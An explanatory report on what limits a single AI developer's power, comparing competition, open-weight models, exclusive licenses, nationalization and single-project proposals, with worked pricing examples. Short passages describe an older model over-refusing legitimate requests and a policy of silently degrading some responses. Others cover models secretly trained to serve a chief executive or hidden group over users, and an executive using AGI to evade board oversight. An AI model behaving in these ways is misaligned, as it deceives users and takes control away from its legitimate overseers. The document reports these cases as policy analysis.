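# Competition, Open Models and the Monopoly License: What Limits a Single AI Developer

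## One developer's influence and what usually limits it

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). People and businesses use these models to write software, look for security flaws and answer questions, so a developer's decisions about its product affect many people who had no part in making them.

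A single AI developer ordinarily can't set terms for everyone, because customers can leave, rivals can catch up, and some capable models are free for anyone to download and run. A government that gave one company the exclusive legal right to build advanced AI would remove those limits. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, starts from the observation that some plans for AI governance would merge western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) into a single project.

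### Prices, access, values and politics

A seller has market power when it can hold prices above cost, or impose terms, without losing its customers. How much power it has depends on the customer's outside option, which is what the customer can turn to after refusing. Suppose a design firm gets $100 worth of work a month from the leading model, and could get $90 worth from a rival's model that costs $20. The rival would leave the firm $70 better off, so the leader can charge at most $30 before the firm switches. If moving its software and retraining its staff would cost the firm the equivalent of $15 a month, the leader can charge up to $45. If the rival closes and nothing replaces it, the leader can charge up to $100. Sellers can raise the cost of switching on purpose. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of cloud-computing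 companies, which charge fees for taking data out and tie customers to multi-year contracts.

A developer's most obvious influence over its customers is the price it sets. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 at $2 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and $10 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both prices are due to double after November 30. A shop that runs its customer-service assistant on Carbon would then pay twice as much for the same conversations, but it could switch to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs what Carbon did before the increase.

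A developer also decides who gets its product. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Restricted release has an obvious safety reason, but it means that a freelance consultant who checks small firms' websites for security flaws, and who fails the vetting, has to use a weaker tool than a competitor who passed.

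A developer also influences users through the values and refusals it trains into the model. A nursing student who asks what dose of a common painkiller is lethal may get an answer, a lecture or a refusal, depending largely on choices the developer made months earlier. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version, according to TecAdmin. This is an improvement, but it also implies that the older version turned away people with good reasons to ask. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers a much more serious risk. If police and armed forces came to rely on one company's AI, and the company had trained it to follow the chief executive over the ordinary chain of command, the officials nominally in charge would lose control of those forces.

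An AI developer can influence politics by proposing policies. Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has put forward a programme inspired by the New Deal ahead of the 2028 US presidential election. It includes tax incentives for people who learn to use AI and new ways for employees to share in ownership and profits. If a candidate promises such a tax break, the idea may have come from an AI company. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that nothing in the proposals obliges companies to share what they gain from automation. Every large industry lobbies, and rivalry limits this kind of influence too, because AI companies often want opposite things from the government. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* recounts that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta,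 urged Washington in July 2026 not to restrict downloadable models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join them.

Customers' freedom to leave limits price rises better than it limits slanted answers. Customers can see a price rise on the invoice, but they may never notice a slant in a model's answers, and then they have no reason to leave over it. Someone with the skill to find the slant and a motive to publish it has to look for it, and Forethought points out that competing developers have both.

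### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Users can reach a closed model only by sending requests over the internet to machines that its developer or the developer's partners control. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, or parameters, and run them. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to make the model work. The developer can no longer reprice or withdraw a downloaded copy. It also can't repair one, which is the closed companies' main objection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and NDTV adds that nobody can restore safeguards that a downloader removes.

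People often loosely call such models open-source. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition reserves the term for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. A model that meets this definition is a better outside option than one released only as weights. With the weights alone, a user has a working copy of the current model. The code and data information also give a would-be rival a start on building the next one, though the rival would still have to pay for the computing.

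### Five arrangements that are easy to confuse

Arguments about an AI monopoly tend to conflate several arrangements that differ in who owns the developer and whether others may build AI.

Rivals are free to overtake a company that leads without legal protection, but that company may still end up as the only developer. Sitaraman and Narechania think that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Forethought doubts that costs would reduce the market to a single firm. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs, though Forethought concedes that one project might still be more efficient. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, describes another route to a single developer, a crash like those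 of the railroad era in which dominant firms absorb their rivals.

Cotra is concerned with how far one developer is ahead of the next. This lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the capability gap can grow while the time gap stays the same. As a hypothetical example, if capability on some measure doubled every year, a company three months ahead would have a model about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If AI systems took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same three-month lead would make its model eight times as capable as the rival's.

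**Ordinary licenses.** An ordinary license is a permit open to any developer that meets the stated conditions. Airline pilots and nuclear power plants both need licenses. Sitaraman and Narechania give safety as one reason the US Congress has restricted entry to an industry. Congress has also wanted to prevent wasteful duplication, such as the kind that bankrupted competing railroads, and to make sure that customers who are expensive to serve still get service. A safety permit doesn't have to limit the number of firms, but regulators pursue the other two aims by keeping some firms out. Safety permits can also keep firms out if only the largest companies can afford to meet the conditions. That would be a form of regulatory capture, a term that covers both regulators who come to serve the firms they regulate and rules that keep those firms' rivals out.

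An **exclusive license**, or monopoly license, gives one company the legal right to build AI above a set level of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and forbids everyone else to. The licensee can remain a private company with private shareholders, but it no longer has competitors. Most of the effects Forethought lists for a single western project would also apply to a licensee. The project would have less incentive to sell better systems to more people for less money, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. It would also grow closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with other developers. The law could require the licensee to sell access widely and submit to oversight, but those requirements would depend on the policy staying in place, while a company under competitive pressure has to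 sell either way.

In a government-run project, the state directs the work itself. In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for a government dam site and factories on the Tennessee River, and the federal authority that followed expanded public control over the region's power. A public project can coexist with private ones, as American parcel post and public libraries do with private sellers. Sitaraman and Narechania propose a similar "public option" for cloud computing.

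**Nationalization** means that the state takes ownership of an existing company, as Ackerman (2026) advocates in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Some proposals involve smaller public stakes. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take equity in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Moon (2026) cited a report that Altman was suggesting 5%, in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A 5% holding would normally give the public a share of the gains without control. Kim also mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Neither device prevents other companies from competing. Even a state that owned an AI company outright could allow competitors, while a state that owned none could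 still ban all but one.

### The developers in late 2026

Several American companies are close to the lead in AI, and which one is ahead depends on the test. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. On Arena, a site where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also competes. Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" in June.

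Most of the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. NDTV cites an estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. However, Alibaba has not released the weights of its Qwen4-Max, and the American companies Nvidia and Meta have both published weights this year. The French company Mistral joined a coalition of eight labs that Nvidia assembled in March to build frontier-grade open models.

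As of the end of November 2026, no government appears to have granted any company an exclusive license to build advanced AI. The US government has been dealing with several developers. Executives from a number of them signed an accord at the White House in September. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) describes the accord as self-regulation with no public authority to impose sanctions. Several developers have also committed computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

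### The positions and what divides them

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, wants competition among many developers, along with open models, to keep every developer in check. Others would concentrate advanced development in one licensed company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* favours many companies under shared safety standards. Ackerman wants public ownership, which R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. These camps disagree about whether competition holds the leading developers to reasonable prices and terms, and whether open models are good enough to switch to. They also disagree about racing (cutting safety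 work or testing to finish before a rival), and so about whether a developer with no rivals at home would take more care. They draw different lessons from earlier legal monopolies and disagree about who would control whom once a government depended on a single supplier.

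## The case for competition and open models as the check

People who want competition to keep AI developers in check generally accept that advanced AI is risky, but they think putting one company or one government office in charge of it would be riskier. In *Plural AI*, Ramez Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and argues that wide access to many models would make people safer. Naam is a computer scientist, investor and science fiction author whose family left Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after reaching America and reading uncensored books.

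Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (July 2026) describes a choice between two futures. In the first, Singleton, the most trustworthy people build a single very powerful AI before anyone else does, and everyone's safety depends on their having designed it well. In the second, Plural, almost everyone can use powerful models from many sources, and people use them to protect themselves and check one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world but still prefers it. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who want concentration.

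That argument depends on what kind of technology AI is. A reader objected to Naam that diversity isn't automatically good, giving nuclear and biological weapons as examples. Naam instead groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that presses could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that they needed full control. Naam thinks the pope had good reason to fear for the Church, since Martin Luther soon used presses to spread his theses across Germany. The analogy is weakest where AI acts on its own, because a printing press only reproduces what people have written. A lack of past disasters is also only weak evidence about a technology this new.

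In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski worries less about tyranny than about who gets to correct mistakes. He takes the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and he considers many leaders of today's AI companies thoughtful. "But good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. Medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors. If AI could threaten the whole species, he argues, more of the best researchers should be studying it, including those outside the companies that build it.

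Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes an economic argument against nationalizing AI companies or taking public stakes in them. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI methods and business models will work, so companies have to try different ones and see what customers buy. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. His argument applies at least as well to an exclusive license, which requires officials to pick a single winner. In November 2026, different tests ranked different developers first, so an official's choice could have depended on which test they trusted.

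Hadshar and Davidson, in a research note for Forethought, take the same side with much less confidence. Their best guess is that a single western project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they say they could easily be wrong. Their note is most useful for its account of how rivals affect each other.

### How customers and rivals limit a developer

Suppose an insurer uses a closed model to summarize claims. Many rival models accept requests in the same format, so the insurer's engineers can point their software at a different model, test it on some old claims and switch. A speaker on the panel *Is Open Source AI Rewriting the Rules* (2026) said that the company Brightwave can swap models in this way and use whichever suits the job. A developer that knows its customers can switch has a reason to treat them well, even if few of them ever leave.

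Governments can switch vendors too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that Anthropic refused to change its product to meet Pentagon demands, and that the government labeled it a "supply-chain risk". Cato points out that the government could simply have canceled the contract and chosen another vendor. If Anthropic had held an exclusive license, the government would have had no other vendor to choose.

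Rivals limit prices by undercutting. If a leader charges far more than its service costs to run, a rival with a nearly equal model can charge somewhat less and still profit on every request. The leader then has to lower its price or lose customers, and the cuts can continue until neither company gains from another. Open models can also undercut the leader. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60% of the price.

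Rivals also make it costly for a developer to keep its best systems to itself. A leader might want to, since its researchers could use an unreleased model to build the next one, and its businesses could use it to outdo its customers. But if a rival sells a comparable system, a leader that withholds its own loses revenue it needs for computing and staff. Forethought argues that a single project would not face this pressure and could keep its privileged access, which is one reason it expects a single project to raise the risk of a coup. The pressure disappears if no rival has a comparable system, or if every developer that has one holds it back. OpenAI has many competitors, and it still offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

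Rival developers can also expose misconduct that customers would miss. For example, a rival could ask a competitor's model ten thousand questions about a pending AI bill, find that the answers consistently favor the competitor's position, and publish the results. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve some person or group against its users' interests. It thinks a single project could install them undetected more easily than competing projects could. Competition also gives developers a reason to publish safety research, to look more responsible than their rivals. Naam wants the whole field "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

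This kind of policing has limits. Two companies that both slant their answers have little reason to expose each other. A rival can usually test a closed model only from the outside, and the developer may be able to interfere with its customers' work. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some responses when users appeared to be using the model to train competing systems. Researchers objected to the undisclosed changes, and Anthropic reversed course. For Konwinski, "the problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." The episode supports his case because outsiders got the policy changed, but it also shows that a developer can use its product against the people who are supposed to keep it in check.

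Users who dislike a model's values can choose another one, provided the models really differ. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly worries that they will become too similar. Developers train their models to give decent results even when a user's request is vague, so websites built with AI tend to have the same font, cards and color gradients. O'Reilly cites the software developer Drew Breunig, who has started using the open-weight models GLM and Kimi because he finds that they take direction better inside the software he has built around them, not because of cost. Uniformity would matter more in answers about religion or abortion than in web design. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and counts the AI itself among the parties.

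### What a downloaded model adds

All of these mechanisms can work among closed developers alone, but customers would still depend on the operator's permission. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out that the operator of a closed service can impose restrictions, raise prices or withdraw access. Krikorian (2026) writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the power to revoke access comes from the developer's contract with its customers, not from the model. Someone who runs a downloaded copy has no such contract. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models.

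A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers can keep using its copy even if the developer later doubles its prices, goes bankrupt or retrains the model to refuse medical questions. The same applies to a country whose foreign supplier comes under political pressure at home. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights end a dependence on single suppliers that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

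The hospital still needs hardware and people who can run the model, and its copy won't improve on its own. Downloading protects the hospital against losing the model it has, but doesn't entitle it to the next one. People who want to misuse the model can also keep their copies.

Most hospitals would probably pay someone else to run the model. Any cloud company with the right hardware can offer a model whose license permits it, and competition among these companies pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. According to *AI is Oil, Not God*, from the business newsletter Not Boring, a company might pay to train a model and then give it away because companies gain when the things people use alongside their products become cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and Dell sells the machines, so both benefit if models are cheap and plentiful. The newsletter calls their support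 for open models selfish but doesn't criticize it, because in its view their interests coincide with those of customers.

Competition and open models may only move the market power somewhere else. Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won’t Be the Only Company Left* argues that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so the profits go to whoever controls the bottlenecks, most obviously chips and computing infrastructure. Customers could end up with a wide choice of models that nearly all run on one company's chips.

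### A pricing example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an inferior open model can hold down a leader's price. Suppose demand for AI services is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units customers buy. The keenest customer would pay almost 100 for a unit, the next slightly less, and so on. Each unit costs 20 to provide.

With full competition, companies undercut each other until the price falls to the unit cost of 20. Customers then buy 100 − 20 = 80 units, and everyone who values a unit at more than it costs to provide gets one.

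Now suppose there is one leading developer, and cloud companies sell an open model at its cost, also 20. Every customer values the open model at 15 less per unit than the leader's. A customer who values the leader's model at 70 values the open one at 55, so buying the open model leaves her 55 − 20 = 35 better off. She will buy from the leader only if she does at least as well there, so 70 − P must be at least 35, and P can be at most 35. The same ceiling applies to every customer, because it equals the open model's price plus the difference in value, 20 + 15 = 35. At that price the leader sells 100 − 35 = 65 units and earns 15 on each, for a profit of 975. A lower price would bring in more customers but less profit.

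If the open model disappears and nothing replaces it, the leader can charge the price P that maximizes its profit, (P − 20) × (100 − P). The two factors add up to 80, so their product is largest when each is 40. The leader therefore charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

The lost surplus is the benefit customers and the developer miss out on because some people who value the service above its cost don't buy it. At a price of 35, customers buy 15 fewer units than under full competition. The most valuable of those units would have produced a net benefit of 15 and the least valuable almost nothing, so the loss is ½ × 15 × 15 = 112.5. At a price of 60, customers buy 40 fewer units, and the loss is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

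| | Price | Units sold | Developers' profit | Customers' surplus | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Leader facing an open model | 35 | 65 | 975 | 2,112.5 | 112.5 |
| Leader with no alternative | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

In the middle row, nobody buys the open model, but it still saves the leader's customers 25 per unit. So a low market share for open models wouldn't prove that they have no effect on prices. The effect depends on their quality. If customers valued the open model at 30 less instead of 15 less, the ceiling would be 50 and the lost surplus would be 450. If they valued it at least 40 less, the ceiling would be at least 60, and the leader could ignore the open model.

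The example leaves out the cost of training. Under full competition, developers earn nothing above their running costs, so they can't pay for the next model. If training cost 1,200, a leader facing the open model would lose money, while a leader whose customers had no alternative would make a profit. The case for competition therefore depends on either developers keeping some profit or someone else, such as a chip company, paying for training.

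### Naam's ranking and what would change his mind

Naam considers competition between several closed developers "substantially better" than a single laboratory, because it is much less risky and makes a monopoly less likely. He says open weight "adds on top of that." The large step in his ranking is therefore from one developer to several, which fits the mechanisms above. Customers need a second developer before they can switch, and rivals have to exist before they can undercut or expose anyone. Open weights help when closed rivals fail together, because a downloaded model still works if they all refuse the same customer or all give in to the same government.

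Naam would reconsider if he came to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He already accepts that people will misuse AI, and he expects software break-ins to get worse before defenders catch up. A model that could cause extinction without anyone misusing it would be different, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, and each additional developer would be another chance to make it. If each of ten developers independently had a 1% chance of building such a model, the chance that at least one of them would do so is nearly 10%. Rivals who expose misconduct would not help if the first failure caused extinction. People who put that risk well above zero can accept most of what Naam says about markets and still reject his conclusion.

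### What the view takes for granted

The case for competition depends on customers being able to switch models at low cost. The Brightwave example suggests that they can, but R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large models "all lament high switching costs". Both could be true, because replacing the model behind a simple summarizing tool is much easier than replacing one after a company has spent a year building its instructions, tests and records around it. O'Reilly warns that the problem may grow, as each new version of the leading models moves more of the product's behavior into the weights, where customers can't see or edit it. In the pricing example, a switching cost of 25 per unit on top of the existing gap of 15 would let the leader charge 60.

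The case for competition also assumes that leads stay small. Mozilla puts the lag of open models at about four months. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, there is no sign that progress is stalling, and the closed companies are best placed to continue it. Some economists expect one company to pull away because training is expensive while answering questions is cheap, and because more users bring more data, which improves the models and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the natural monopoly conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are wrong, competition could end even without a monopoly license.

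Finally, capable models have to be for sale. If developers reserve their best systems for selected customers, everyone else can only choose among weaker ones. Konwinski thinks this is already happening. Training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars, and universities have almost no access to the most advanced systems. He doesn't regard a handful of secretive companies as a truly competitive market, so he wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with enough computing power to work on the most advanced models. He concedes that the commons would never have as much money as the largest companies, but hopes that a smaller budget would push its researchers toward designs and safety methods that those companies overlook.

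## The case for a single licensed developer

Konwinski distrusts a handful of secretive companies, so he wants more people to study advanced AI. Others share his distrust but want a single project to build the most advanced systems, usually under one or more governments. Several of them would forbid anyone else from building such systems.

Apart from stray remarks online, nobody appears to have proposed giving a private company an exclusive license to build advanced AI. In American politics, the idea appears as an accusation against AI regulation, which Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, thinks could cement the dominance of the largest companies. Anyone arguing for such a license would have to borrow from advocates of public monopolies, many of whose arguments would also apply to a private one.

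### What the nearest advocates propose

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he meant it to alert American leaders to AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet threat. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, these companies and others would sell civilian products privately. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly making a forecast, but he also calls the Project the only sane option. He doesn't explicitly propose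 a ban on American developers who stay outside it.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris (2025), is based on a year of research into how such a project could work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalize AI companies, hire them as contractors or steer them with incentives, but they expect any realistic version to be a public-private partnership, probably overseen by the Department of Energy. Officials would supervise the project and oversee its security, while the companies did the technical work. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and would share the profits from any that the project could safely sell. Harris and Harris want those investments concentrated in a single project. They suggest that merging companies could divide the revenue according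 to their market value, and they admit that this would bring a real risk of regulatory capture.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further. A treaty would make its proposed consortium the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Member countries would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and only then move on to stronger ones. The paper doesn't discuss whether governments would agree to this. *Taking control* (2023) also gives MAGIC the job of preventing others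 from building advanced AI illegally.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty makes an exception for developers who get the project's approval and accept checks that their model can't do much to automate AI research. The treaty's compute limit is 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's.

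The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. The other founders would hold 15% between them, so they and the United States could barely reach that threshold if they all agreed.

The Forethought plan comes closest to a private license. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and choosing them would be a major decision. The project would own the resulting models, but its members could vote to give a private company the intellectual property and the right to commercialize it. If they hired a single company and then gave it those rights, that company would hold something very close to an exclusive license.

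Forethought offers the plan tentatively. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished research that the organization doesn't currently plan to pursue. The plan's author has also become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

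### Why one developer might be safer

Suppose two companies have nearly equal models, and each would like three more months for testing. Whichever releases first will take customers from the other, so both may skip the tests even though both would prefer that neither did. A company with no domestic rival wouldn't face this pressure from within its own country. Aschenbrenner fears that competition could push every company through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the AI research and improve very quickly, without pausing. Competition may also weaken security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he suspected that the company's leaders had cynically calculated that better security would slow them in the race, while the government would barely punish them for poor security. He stressed that this was only a guess.

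A single domestic developer could also pause for longer without losing its lead. If the leading American company were two months ahead of its closest American rival and eight months ahead of its closest foreign one, it could stop work for two months before another company caught up. An exclusive license would extend that to eight. Aschenbrenner describes officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because some safety measurements look ambiguous. Forethought argues that even a few months could be hugely valuable at that stage, because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research themselves. But a private licensee would lose revenue while it waited, so the government might have to order the pause.

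Foreign rivals would still limit how long a national project could wait. Harris and Harris want to extend the American lead partly by actively delaying China's progress, and they acknowledge this could escalate the conflict. MAGIC would avoid the problem only if every country capable of building advanced AI joined and obeyed the rules. Its researchers could then stop whenever they failed to show a model was safe, and wait for a breakthrough.

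Security is another reason to concentrate development. A spy who copies a model's weights has the model, so if five companies have similar models, he can pick the one with the weakest defenses. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal weights without extensive help from US intelligence agencies. That help, which would include vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, would be easier to provide at one organization than at five.

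Harris and Harris visited a data center with former special forces operators. One of the operators thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the center's security lead said repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris put the facility's value at about $2 billion. They think superintelligence would require a security standard that includes a completely isolated network, regular device inspections and formal verification of important hardware. A former Israeli cyber operative told them this standard would be very hard to meet.

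But putting everything at one site also gives attackers a single target. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States couldn't hide such a large facility from China. Intelligence specialists also told them that spreading the computers across several campuses would leave the links between campuses too vulnerable. Forethought would accept more than one site, with half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches.

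Merging would let developers combine their computing power. Suppose five companies each have 200,000 AI chips. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, a training run that would take one company ten months would take all five together two months. They could also use some of the chips for safety tests that no single company would pay for. Aschenbrenner wants Western countries to bring together their best scientists and every suitable chip they can find, mainly to stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

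Officials might also find one developer easier to hold accountable. They would know whom to question after an accident, and inspectors could get to know one organization well. Harris and Harris say they repeatedly heard that some AI companies carefully filter what they tell the government. They want officials to be able to talk directly to the technical researchers, which would take fewer people if there were only one company. Aschenbrenner points out that the United States keeps its nuclear weapons in check through one chain of command, backed by laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders, rather than by letting many companies have their own arsenals. His comparison supports a government project better than a private license, because a company's chief executive doesn't head that chain of command.

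Finally, fewer developers would mean fewer separate chances to make a fatal mistake. In the earlier example of ten developers with a 1% risk each, a single licensee could be nine times as dangerous as any one of them and still leave the world safer. This depends on the risks being independent, which they wouldn't be if all ten developers relied on the same flawed method.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction, but they expect it to be harder to secure and control.

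### The natural-monopoly argument

One firm may be able to serve the AI market more cheaply than several, because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If several developers train similar models, each pays for much the same training.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and lasts a year, and serving each of its billion customers for that year costs $20. One firm would spend $10 billion on training and $20 billion on service, or $30 per customer. If five firms each trained a model and shared the customers, they would spend $50 billion on training and the same $20 billion on service, or $70 per customer. The four additional models cost $40 billion, and customers gain little from them if all five are equally good at the same tasks.

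More generally, if *n* firms each spend *F* on training, serve *Q* customers in total and spend *c* on serving each one, the average cost per customer is *c* + *nF*/*Q*. One firm is always cheapest under these assumptions, but its advantage shrinks as the market grows. With five billion customers, the average cost would be $22 for one firm and $30 for five, so the gap falls from $40 to $8. All five firms might survive in a market that large, so a government that wanted the saving would have to keep four of them out.

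The saving is smaller if the models differ. Five firms that try five methods may discover something that one firm would have missed, as Thierer's argument about experimentation suggests. Advocates of a single project also can't claim both the saving and a more capable system, because a government that spends the $40 billion on training a larger model saves nothing. Naam goes further and denies that frontier AI is a natural monopoly.

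Even a real saving might not reach customers. In the billion-customer example, a licensee with costs of $30 could charge customers $80, which is more than the $70 it would cost five firms to serve them. The natural-monopoly argument therefore depends on some way of controlling the licensee's prices.

Sitaraman and Narechania describe the tools that American law has used for utilities such as telephone and energy companies. A regulator can set prices that cover the company's costs and give it a reasonable return on its investment. With a 10% return on the $10 billion spent on training, the price in the example would be $31. A nondiscrimination rule could stop the licensee from charging a rival maker of legal software more than it charges its own legal-software division. Or the government could ban the licensee from selling legal software. Sitaraman and Narechania think this ban, called structural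 separation, can be easier to enforce than a nondiscrimination rule, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

They also suggest that restricting entry might prevent wasteful investment in AI models, given the high fixed costs. But they don't propose a single licensee, and much of their paper is about the dangers of concentration. For example, if only one firm offered such models, a faulty model could spread errors widely, and a price regulator could not prevent that.

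### Why a government might choose a company

A government persuaded by these arguments could build its own laboratory. But most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside the government, thought it would be bad at running a superintelligence project day to day. AI research moves quickly and unpredictably, so its managers have to commit people and money at short notice. Aschenbrenner, who favors government control, notes that before the Manhattan Project the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive only $6,000 (about $135,000 today) for his research on nuclear chain reactions.

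Private companies already employ many of the researchers a project would need. Forethought worries that the best of them might be reluctant to work for a government, particularly under an unpopular president. The companies also have the money. Harris and Harris cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would pay for the whole project unless AI had already shown abilities comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and by then it might be too late to build a secure project. They would have private investors fund capabilities and the government fund security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control, which investors have too little reason to fund.

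A license could work in much the same way, with the government offering protection from competition in return for strict conditions. A company that expected to keep its customers for ten years might also invest more in safety than one that feared losing them next month. But it would also have less to fear from doing a poor job.

Advocates of public projects object that companies aren't set up to govern. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI progress is so fast that the first AGI project could dominate the world. A private developer's AI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. An executive who controlled such a system might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society, would hold power over everyone else. Democratic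 governments have long experience of limiting political power, and citizens have more reason to accept their authority.

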